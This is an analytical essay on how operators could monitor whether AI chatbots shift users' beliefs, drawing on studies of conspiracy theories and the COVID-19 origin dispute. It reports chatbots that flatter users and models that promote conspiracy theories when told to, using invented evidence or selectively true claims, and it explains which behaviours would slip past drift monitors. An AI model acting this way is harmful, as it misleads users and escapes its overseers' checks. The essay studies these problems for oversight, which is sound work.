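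In some conditions, the movement test rejects Bayesian updating less often than a test of zero average drift does. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 sequences of beliefs, the drift test rejected Bayesian updating 52% of the time and the movement test 6% of the time, about as often as it would by chance. They suggest this may be desirable if the aim is to find faulty reasoning. The difference arises because the movement test gives little weight to beliefs near 50%, which also makes it insensitive to manipulation in that range.

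Users' habits can also trigger an alarm. In another simulation, people gave their earlier beliefs slightly too little weight at each of 20 steps, and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 66%. Careless answers have a similar effect. If each reported belief contains a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the excess movement rises by 0.02, which is large compared with the 0.029 in the example.

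Random errors push the Martingale Score in the other direction. A user who happens to overstate her belief the first time will tend to give a lower number the second time. If users' true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, errors of this size produce a slope of −0.2 by themselves. That could hide entrenchment twice as large as the models showed on ChangeMyView.

### Flattery that passes both tests

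A flattering chatbot may favour neither side of a question, because it agrees with each user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a chatbot that produces evidence as if the user's guess were correct, and users who assume the evidence is unbiased. They prove that the average belief across users stays the same, while individual users become more confident in their first guess.

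In the running example, 30% of users would guess that the statement is true and 70% that it is false. The chatbot gives each of them a report that supports their guess 70% of the time. The share who get a report supporting the statement is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%, which is what a Bayesian at 30% expects. Average belief therefore stays at 30%, and movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.029.

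An honest system talking to calibrated users about many statements would give the same figures. Only someone who knows the answers can tell the two systems apart. The honest one improves users' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18, and the flatterer worsens it to 0.24.

Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no instruction to flatter them. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots told to be agreeable did.

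Cruder flattery is easier to detect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that chooses whichever response most strengthens the view the user has just stated. If every user in the running example hears support for their own guess, those at 30% end at 25.9% on average. With a matching group at 70%, the Martingale Score is +0.21. But an honest system discussing a single false statement would also move the users at 30% to an average of 25.9%, through the same mixture of reports.

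The table compares these cases. Each row combines two groups of users with opposite starting beliefs. Reports are right 90% of the time for the miscalibrated users and 70% of the time for the calibrated ones. The users whom the chatbot flatters assume that reports are right 70% of the time.

| Conversations | Martingale Score | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, calibrated users at 30% and 70% | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
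| Honest, overconfident users at 10% and 90% | −0.20 | 0.059 | −0.003 |
| Honest, underconfident users at 30% and 70% | +0.60 | 0.097 | 0.145 |
| Flattery that supports the user's guess 70% of the time | 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Flattery that always supports the user's guess | +0.21 | 0.027 | 0.043 |

Harmful flattery and honest correction can also cancel out. Suppose a group of overconfident users starts with an average belief of 90%. The system corrects half of them, lowering their average to 82.2%, and flatters the other half, raising theirs to 97.8%. The overall average is still 90%. If the reverse happens among users who start at 10%, with correction raising one half to 17.8% and flattery lowering the other to 2.2%, both tests give a perfect result even though half of the users are now more wrong. Augenblick and Rabin warn that combining data can hide opposite errors, and in their own data,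 overreaction in early periods nearly balanced underreaction in later ones.

### What the tests can do with one disputed question

Both tests need a lot of data. The *Martingale Score* paper used more than 100 questions for each setup. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take just over a hundred conversations like the one in the running example.

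These conversations also have to cover different questions. If a thousand users who start at 30% all discuss the same true statement with an honest system, movement averages 0.034 and uncertainty rises by 0.004, which counts as a violation. The Martingale Score has the same problem, because undecided users move further than nearly certain ones, which gives the regression a slope.

One of Augenblick and Rabin's results does apply to a single person and a single question. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. This limit is very high, because her belief would have to swing between 20% and 80% six times to exceed it.

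The movement test has no matching limit for too little movement. If a system nudges a user from 50% to almost 100% in a hundred steps of half a point, the total movement is only 0.0025, which could still be Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an observer who expects a politician to lose if he makes a gaffe, and who becomes slightly more confident that he will win each day he doesn't make one. An AI system that steered someone gradually over several months could produce the same series of small changes.

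### Borrowing answers from questions that resolve

Only the answers can distinguish the honest system from the flattering one, so operators could test a system on questions whose answers will soon be known. If it passes, they could assume that it behaves the same way on questions that never resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a similar approach for predictions about artificial general intelligence. Nobody can yet check how well calibrated forecasters are there, so it proposes holding tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the forecasters who do best.

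A drift monitor could ask users about next quarter's inflation or an upcoming court ruling and let them discuss it with the AI system. Once enough questions have resolved, the operators can measure every term in the formula (q − p) × D. For the overconfident users at 90%, they would learn that honest conversations should lower the average by 7.8 points, and could use that drop as the null hypothesis instead of zero. They could also identify the flatterer, whose D would be zero. Someone still has to choose the questions and decide what will count as the answer, but opponents can agree on both before they know who is right.

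Some evidence suggests that habits of updating carry over between questions. In the forecasting tournament, people who moved their beliefs too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who gave more forecasts than average. But these were all geopolitical questions that eventually resolved, so the result does not show whether the habits carry over to questions that never resolve.

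The *Martingale Score* results are mixed on whether a model's ranking on forecasting carries over to other domains. Without a special prompt, the three models with the lowest chain-of-thought slopes on forecasting also had the three lowest on ChangeMyView and on paper reviews. When the prompt encouraged critical thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest slope of the six models on forecasting but the highest on ChangeMyView. Operators using that prompt who chose the least entrenched model by its forecasts would have picked the most entrenched one for arguments about values. The slopes also differed in size, with an average nearly three times as high on ChangeMyView as on forecasting.

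Questions that resolve quickly may also differ from the ones people care about most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament on threats to human survival, which was partly meant to test whether people who forecast accurately in the short term tend to make particular long-term forecasts. Only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-term and on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track records to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

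A developer has a further reason to treat the two kinds of question differently, because errors on questions that resolve eventually become apparent. A bad result on those questions is therefore stronger evidence than a good one about how the system handles questions that never resolve. If a system flatters users about next month's inflation figures, it probably flatters them about tax policy too, where no figure will ever prove it wrong. But honesty about inflation may only reflect training on questions with known answers.

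Operators can narrow the gap by choosing questions close to the dispute. For the food additive, they could ask users to predict the result of a trial that is under way. That would not work for a question such as whether taxes should be higher, because even with a complete set of economic forecasts, people would still disagree about what is fair.

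## Conspiracy theories: drift when the answer is widely agreed

Conspiracy theories are the easiest case for a drift monitor because almost everyone who has studied them gives the same answer, even though the questions have no resolution date. For example, a monitor's operators could set the reference probability q that NASA faked the moon landings close to zero without much argument.

Wide agreement on the answer also simplifies the null hypothesis. When q is zero, the expected drift from honest information, (q − p) × D, becomes −p × D, which can't be positive. If users start at 80%, their average belief might fall by anything from zero to 80 points, depending on how informative their conversations are. The operators don't have to estimate D, because a rise is suspicious at every value of D. They can also follow a single theory instead of a pool, since they know which of the two possible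 averages an honest system would produce.

### Talking believers out of a theory

Most of the evidence comes from one research group and its collaborators. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, summarized each theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which had instructions to persuade them that it was false, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024).

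Belief fell by about 20%, or roughly 16 points for someone who started at 80, and the effect was just as large two months later. About one participant in four disavowed the theory. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses and the same fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).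 The basic finding therefore looks sound.

A monitor with a null of zero drift would have flagged this system, even though the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that a professional fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and the rest true. The conversations also did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened. Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) gives the examples of MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, and Operation Northwoods, a 1962 Pentagon proposal to stage attacks and blame them on Cuba.

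### The same models arguing the other way

When the 2024 results came out, the public health researcher John Kerr asked in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* whether a chatbot would be equally persuasive if told to argue that conspiracy theories are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In three experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

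The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory averaged 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these shifts could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. When assigned to promote the theory, the model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, as the unprotected version did, and raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

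The fourth experiment compared four newer models, three of which moved people even further. The table shows the average drift for the set-ups in which the model usually argued its assigned side, and the share of its supporting claims that a fact-checking model rated false.

| Model | Drift when arguing for the theory (points) | Drift when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
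|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It declined outright in about 16% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Participants it was supposed to mislead ended up 14 points less convinced of the theory.

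A monitor that measured only the size of the drift could not distinguish the first experiment's debunker from its deceiver. The spread of individual changes differs a little, with 16% of people in the debunking group moving by 40 points or more, against 7% in the other group. But most people in both groups moved less than that, so the difference would be a weak basis for accusing a system. The sign of the drift separates the two, provided the operators already know that the theories are false. With q at zero, a rise of 13.6 points is outside the honest range for every value of D.

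Users can be satisfied with an AI that misleads them, so their opinions of it don't reliably show whether it did. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it misled them and by 0.37 after it debunked the theory. The second experiment gave similar ratings, though the difference in trust was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading AI was rated better because all the participants had picked a theory they found partly credible, so it was agreeing with them. However, when the researchers pooled all four experiments, including only conversations where the AI followed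 its instructions, the ratings favoured the debunking AI.

The posts people would share changed very differently from their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that proportion by less than nine points with both Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. Monitoring posts instead of beliefs, because posts are easier to collect, would have missed most of the deception.

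### Whether the drift survives a correction

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information. Then they had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in the earlier transcript. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below the start. The participant whose belief had risen from 49 to 99 ended at 10.

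These measurements were taken right after the correction, so they don't show how long its effect lasts. People also received the correction minutes after the deception and with a frank admission, which is unusual for corrections.

The fourth experiment suggests that corrections could help monitor drift. Both groups had the corrective second conversation, which reversed the effect of promoting the theories but preserved the effect of debunking them. Operators could give a sample of users a fact-check of their own conversation and measure how much of the drift remains. They would need a reference answer for each claim instead of one for the whole theory, and people who disagree about the theory may find it easier to agree on the claims. The method would presumably work less well on a system that had misled people without saying anything false.

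### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the standard GPT-4o had instructions to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but promoting the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two thirds less than before.

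This happened for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, it did argue for the theory and was 64% as effective as the standard model had been without the rule. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the conversations where the model changed sides. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that those conversations account for only about two fifths of it, and that the rest comes from true arguments being less persuasive than invented ones.

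When the model tried to raise belief in mostly false theories, it still did so by seven or eight points, using claims that were nearly all accurate. The experiments without the rule showed the same pattern. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, only slightly less than the overall averages.

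Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, a term the paper takes from 2017 research by the psychologist Todd Rogers and others. An AI can palter by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or pairing two true claims so that they imply a false one. If someone wonders whether the US government carried out the September 11 attacks, for example, the AI could give a long, accurate description of Operation Northwoods, a Pentagon proposal to stage attacks on Americans. The proposal provides almost no evidence about who planned the 2001 attacks, but a person who hears only about Northwoods may well find the theory more believable.

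The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* also used only true findings, and the judge's average belief did not change because she knew how he had chosen them. Participants in these experiments didn't know how the AI had chosen its facts, so their average belief rose.

Checking individual claims, as researchers have mostly done with election chatbots, would not catch much of this. The direction of the drift is a better test here because belief in false theories rose. But that test passes any system that argues for the right conclusion, even if it uses false claims to do so. When the unprotected GPT-4o debunked theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, but its users' beliefs still moved toward the truth, so a monitor with q at zero would not have flagged it. Operators who care about how a system persuades people, as well as what they end up believing, need both tests.

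### What in the conversation moves people

If honest and dishonest persuasion worked by different means, a monitor could use those means to tell them apart. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of a debunking conversation matter, using two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They started from the 2024 design and changed one thing at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

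| What the researchers did | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the 2024 conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform instead of persuading | 1 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 1 | 13.8 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 1 | 3.8 |
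| Repeated the 2024 conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| Replaced the conversation with a single tailored message | 2 | 11.8 |
| Had the AI discuss an unrelated topic | 2 | 1.4 |

Of the versions tested, only the one without facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. The AI still told people that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

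Two further variations tested whether the fall was a product of how the researchers measured belief. In one, they left participants' own evidence out of the statement to be rated, in case people were only conceding that a particular argument was wrong, and belief fell by 13.3 points. In the other, they took the first rating before participants had elaborated on their reasons, and belief fell by 10.3 points. It also doesn't seem to matter much that the messenger is a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and found no significant difference.

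The first experiment in *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects that it missed. The single message, for instance, had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

These results show that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence, but a monitor can infer little about an AI's aim from drift. Belief fell by about as much whether the AI was instructed to inform or to persuade, and whether or not participants knew its aim. Being full of facts doesn't vindicate a conversation either, because debunking and deception both rely on people's response to apparent facts. Costello and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they can't check it mid-conversation.

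### Who decides which theories are false

A reference answer lets us tell correction from deception, which we can't do from the size of the drift, users' trust or the style of argument. But someone has to supply that answer. In these experiments, participants chose the theories, a language model screened their descriptions, and the researchers decided which way the AI would argue. In the 2024 study and *Just the Facts*, they had it argue against whatever theory a participant named.

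This treats "conspiracy theory" as if it meant "false theory". Costello and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as a claim, contrary to the publicly accepted account, that people secretly coordinated to bring about something of public interest. They acknowledge that not all of them are false. Their reference answer is in effect the accepted account, which is reliable on the moon landings but less so where the public has been lied to.

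They also checked how many of the theories were false. An AI model with live web access, whose verdicts tend to match those of professional fact-checkers, rated each participant's theory from 0 to 100. It rated 91% below 40, which the researchers counted as false, and 2% at 60 or above, which they counted as true. An error rate this small would barely affect the results of a monitor that pools thousands of users, but 2% of the 3,996 participants is about 80 people, and the AI they talked to argued against the theory with roughly half of them. If the ratings are correct, that AI tried to talk roughly 40 people out of something true, and a monitor that assumed every theory was false would have counted its successes as corrections.

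The theories also included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The accepted answer on that question changed within a couple of years, so an operator who had put the idea on a list of false theories in 2020 would have had to take it off.

The difficulty is greatest when a theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested a debunking chatbot soon after two shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the shootings either talked to the chatbot, read a sheet of 15 facts with sources, or discussed cats and dogs with an AI. The chatbot reduced belief, although even investigators knew little at that stage.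 It was also supposed to acknowledge when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

Nobody could reasonably have set q at zero in those first days. The exact value of q matters much less for users who already believe the theory than for everyone else. If believers are at 80%, honest information should lower their belief whether q is 1% or 40%, so the operators only have to agree that these users are too confident. But users at 5% should become more suspicious on average if the right figure is 10%, and a monitor that assumed zero would wrongly flag this as manipulation.

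People who had talked to the chatbot about the first attempt on Trump's life were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. That is desirable if those theories are false, but the conversations contained no evidence about the second attempt, because it had not yet happened.

Real conspiracies can be used to check for this sort of blanket scepticism. Suppose users start with 80% belief in both a set of false theories and a set of documented conspiracies. One system lowers belief in the false theories to 64% and leaves the documented ones at 80%. Its D, the gap between average later belief in true and in false statements, is 0.16. Another system lowers both to 64%, so its D is zero, and it has only made people doubt anything that sounds like a plot. A monitor that tracked only the false theories would give the two systems identical results. The 2024 finding on MK Ultra and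 Operation Northwoods is reassuring because it suggests that the AI's effect was closer to the first pattern.

The same statements can test the monitor. If it raises an alarm when a system tells users about MK Ultra and their belief in it rises, the operators know their own list of answers is wrong. But this test can only use conspiracies that have already come to light. A monitor built in 1970, before the public knew about MK Ultra, would probably have classed it as a false theory and flagged any system that persuaded people it was real.

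## The origin of COVID-19: when the accepted answer changes

An accepted answer can also become disputed while a monitor is running, as happened with the origin of COVID-19. The virus probably reached people either from an infected animal or through an accident during laboratory research. The first known cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. Operators writing an answer key in the spring of 2020 would have had authoritative sources for marking a laboratory origin as false. Five years later, they could have found official support for either answer.

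### What the authorities said, and when

The first virologists to examine the virus noticed unfamiliar features and wondered whether someone had engineered it, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026). They changed their minds after finding the same features in other virus families. In March 2020, five scientists published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that they did "not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", as quoted in The Disinformation Chronicle's *NIH Demands Answers From Nature Medicine Over Ghostwritten COVID Origins Paper*.

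Some government analysts were less sure. In May 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, wrote an assessment that treated a laboratory accident as a serious possibility, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. The assessment was classified, so nobody running a public monitor could have read it.

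On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that called the virus "man-made or manufactured". After consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, it had put the claim on the same list as the idea that vaccines cause autism. It dropped the rule on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Both announcements are updates to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a notice by a Facebook vice-president (Rosen, 2020). Fortune (2021) reported that the reversal came as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin.

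In an October 2021 report, four U.S. intelligence agencies favoured an animal origin with low confidence and one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). By January 2025, the FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA favoured one with low confidence, as Hart notes in *The Lab-Leak Memos*. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured an animal origin, according to the January 2025 memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

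WHO's advisory group published its assessment in June 2025, after more than three years of work. The group concluded that the available scientific data best support an animal origin, but that it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. In 2026, 23 of its 27 original members repeated in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin.

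The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) went further than the government's own agencies, calling a laboratory leak the "true origins" of the virus. In June 2026, the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under the ODNI headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referring to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute. DiResta went through the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026) and found no intelligence assessment that reached the headline's conclusion. In November 2026, the director of the National Institutes of Health asked *Nature Medicine* to investigate whether Fauci and others had secretly helped write the 2020 paper, and suggested retracting it. The paper's lead author denies that anyone secretly helped write it.

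### The evidence on each side

The case for an animal origin centres on Wuhan's Huanan market. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) summarizes three studies of the market. Two from 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around it, and one from 2024 placed the virus and susceptible wild animals in the same part of it. Michael Worobey, a biologist who worked on these studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. WHO's advisory group also considers it possible that an infected person brought the virus to the market, and that the market only helped it spread.

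The case for a laboratory accident starts with the outbreak's location. In testimony to the US Senate, Ebright (2024) pointed out that in 2019 Wuhan's laboratories had the world's largest collection of SARS-related bat coronaviruses, and that they had the full genome of the new virus's closest relative identified before the outbreak. But there is no evidence that any of these laboratories had the virus itself or an immediate ancestor.

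China has refused WHO's requests for staff health records, safety audits and interviews at the laboratories, and has not provided the details WHO wanted about animals sold at the markets. Independent investigators have therefore been unable to look for direct evidence of an accident, so the lack of it is only weak evidence against one. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the failure to find an infected animal as evidence against a natural origin.

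Two surveys used expert judgement to estimate the probability of each origin. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries, who on average gave a natural origin 77% and a research accident 21%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports similar figures, 74% and 25%, from 54 forecasters with excellent records. Ten of them thought an accident most likely, and ten weeks of discussion with the others did not resolve their disagreement. The two groups mostly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had acted as if they were hiding an accident or as an authoritarian government would in any crisis.

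### One drift, five verdicts

Suppose users give a laboratory origin a 40% chance on average, their conversations have an informativeness D of 0.15, and their average belief rises to 43%. The operators calculate the expected drift as (q − p) × D and use it as a point null.

The table applies this to five authorities, each at a stated date. Only the expert survey gave a probability. The other values of q are illustrative translations of words into numbers, and the starting belief and D are illustrative too. The last column estimates how many users' results the betting test would need before raising an alarm, assuming that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and the sceptic bets well.

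| Authority | Position on a laboratory origin | q | Expected drift (points) | Users before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' paper, March 2020 | Not plausible | 2% | −5.7 | about 40 |
| Facebook, May 2021 | No longer grounds for removing a post | 50% | +1.5 | about 600 |
| Expert survey, February 2024 | 21% on average | 21% | −2.9 | about 65 |
| CIA, January 2025 | More likely than not, low confidence | 60% | +3.0 | no alarm expected |
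| White House, 2025 | The true origin | 98% | +8.7 | about 65 |

The system behaves identically in every row. An operator who relied on the 2020 paper would conclude that the system is moving users away from the truth, and the monitor would raise an alarm almost at once. An operator who relied on the CIA's assessment would conclude that the system is doing exactly what an honest system should. An operator who relied on the White House would also raise an alarm, but because users moved too little, perhaps because the system was playing down the evidence for a leak.

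Dates alone do not explain the differences, because the expert survey and the CIA's assessment are less than a year apart but imply opposite directions of drift.

The CIA's figure is also the easiest to dispute. Low confidence describes the quality of the evidence, which may be "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" (Fortune, 2025), not a probability. Any q above 50% is consistent with the agency's statement. The expected drift is +1.7 points at 51% and +6 at 80%, so the perfect match in the table depends on the choice of 60%.

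Because this is a single question, an honest system would produce a drift of +9 points if the virus came from a laboratory and −6 if it did not. A drift of +3 would therefore be odd in either case, but nobody could measure D precisely enough to accuse a system on that basis, particularly when all users hear about the same incomplete public evidence.

The wording of the statement matters too. Facebook's rule covered claims that the virus was man-made, but a natural virus collected from bats could also have escaped from a laboratory. A monitor that used the rule to judge beliefs about any laboratory origin would have treated the escape of a natural virus as false, though the rule did not cover that claim.

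### Following the current consensus

The simplest remedy is to update q whenever the accepted answer changes. The betting test doesn't have to start again, because the sceptic's bet on each user has to be fair only under the null hypothesis in force that day. A new q therefore changes the odds only on later bets. The operators must not revise the odds on bets whose results they have already seen.

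But someone has to decide whose view counts as the consensus. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described the Wuhan research as "now widely viewed" as the source of the pandemic, yet four out of five experts in the 2024 survey considered a natural origin more than 50% likely. The accepted answer can also change without new evidence. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the agency's shift did not result from new intelligence. A monitor tied to the CIA's assessment would still have started to judge the same conversations differently in January 2025.

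Following the consensus also penalizes systems that are ahead of it. Suppose users in April 2020 gave a laboratory origin a 10% probability, and an AI system accurately told them that no outsider had inspected the laboratories. Honest information should lower their belief by 1.2 points if q is 2%, but raise it by 1.7 points if q is 21%, the experts' later average. A developer who wanted to avoid alarms in 2020 would have trained the system to dismiss the possibility of a laboratory origin. If enough people had then learned about the subject from such systems, the consensus might have taken longer to change.

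### Using the spread of expert opinion

Operators who don't want to choose one authority could build an interval null from the range of expert views. Ackerman and colleagues published the distribution of individual answers, which makes this possible. The calculation below counts any probability an expert did not assign to a natural origin as probability of a laboratory origin, which slightly overstates support for a laboratory origin.

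If the operators keep the middle half of the experts, q ranges from about 5% to just under 40%. The permitted drift then ranges from about −5 points to just below zero, so a drift of +3 triggers an alarm. If they keep the middle four fifths, q ranges from nearly zero to a little over 70%, the permitted drift ranges from about −6 to +5 points, and +3 doesn't trigger an alarm. Whether the alarm is triggered depends on how many dissenting experts the operators discard, and no statistical principle determines that number.

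The narrower range would flag even a system that left beliefs unchanged. The wider range would allow one system to raise users' belief by four points in each conversation until it reached about 70%, and another to push it down toward zero.

The choice of experts also affects the range. Only 15% of the 1,138 people Ackerman and colleagues invited gave usable answers. To protect participants from retaliation, the researchers excluded countries that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia. Chinese scientists might have answered differently. Such estimates can also shift with what people have just read. When the client who had commissioned the superforecasters' survey sent them questions and a reading list covering both sides, their average for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%, before further discussion brought it back to 74%.

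A survey also takes time. This one appeared four years after the pandemic began, too late to help in 2020, when operators most needed a range. They could have polled experts themselves, but many of those experts might have deferred to the new paper in *Nature Medicine*. Even so, the spread of opinion is probably the best of the three remedies for this question, because it shows the disagreement and its wider range includes both camps' views.

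### Suspending the monitor on this question

The operators could instead stop judging drift on the origin of COVID-19 until the evidence improves. This would avoid false accusations but leave users unprotected on a subject in which several governments have a stake. Intelligence officials say the question may never be resolved, so the suspension might be permanent.

It would also create an incentive to manufacture disputes. If official disagreement is enough to switch off the monitor, a government or company could protect a system that spreads a false claim by publicly endorsing the claim. The operators would need a rule for deciding which disputes are genuine, and they would again have to argue about whose opinion is reasonable.

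A partial suspension would preserve some of the monitoring. Instead of asking users where the virus came from, the operators could ask about the state of the evidence, such as whether anyone has found an infected animal from the market or what probability the average expert gave in the 2024 survey. People who disagree about the origin can agree on these answers. If a system told users that virologists were evenly split, it would move their answers away from the survey's 77%, and the monitor could detect that. The monitor would still miss a system that reported every such fact correctly but steered users by emphasizing some facts over others.

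### When a reasonable answer is overturned

A statement with a 2% probability can still turn out to be true. If operators keep a list of fifty statements that each deserve 2%, they should expect one to be true, and there is a 64% chance that at least one is. A single reversal is therefore poor evidence that they chose their answers badly. The better test is whether the evidence at the time justified the probability they assigned.

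By that standard, the two parts of the 2020 answer have to be judged separately. The virologists' conclusion that nobody had deliberately engineered the virus has held up well. WHO's advisory group found no scientific evidence that favoured manipulation over natural evolution, and its report lists the absence of genetic engineering among the points US agencies agreed on in 2021. Facebook thus withdrew a rule against a claim that is still probably false. But it had treated the question as settled enough to delete posts, when it could have labelled them and shown them to fewer people, as it did with other claims that fact-checkers rated false.

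The virologists' broader statement, that no laboratory scenario was plausible, was harder to justify. Ruling out an accident would have required records from the Wuhan laboratories, which outsiders did not have in 2020 and still lack. A q of 2% for any laboratory origin was therefore too confident, and finding the infected animal now would not change that.

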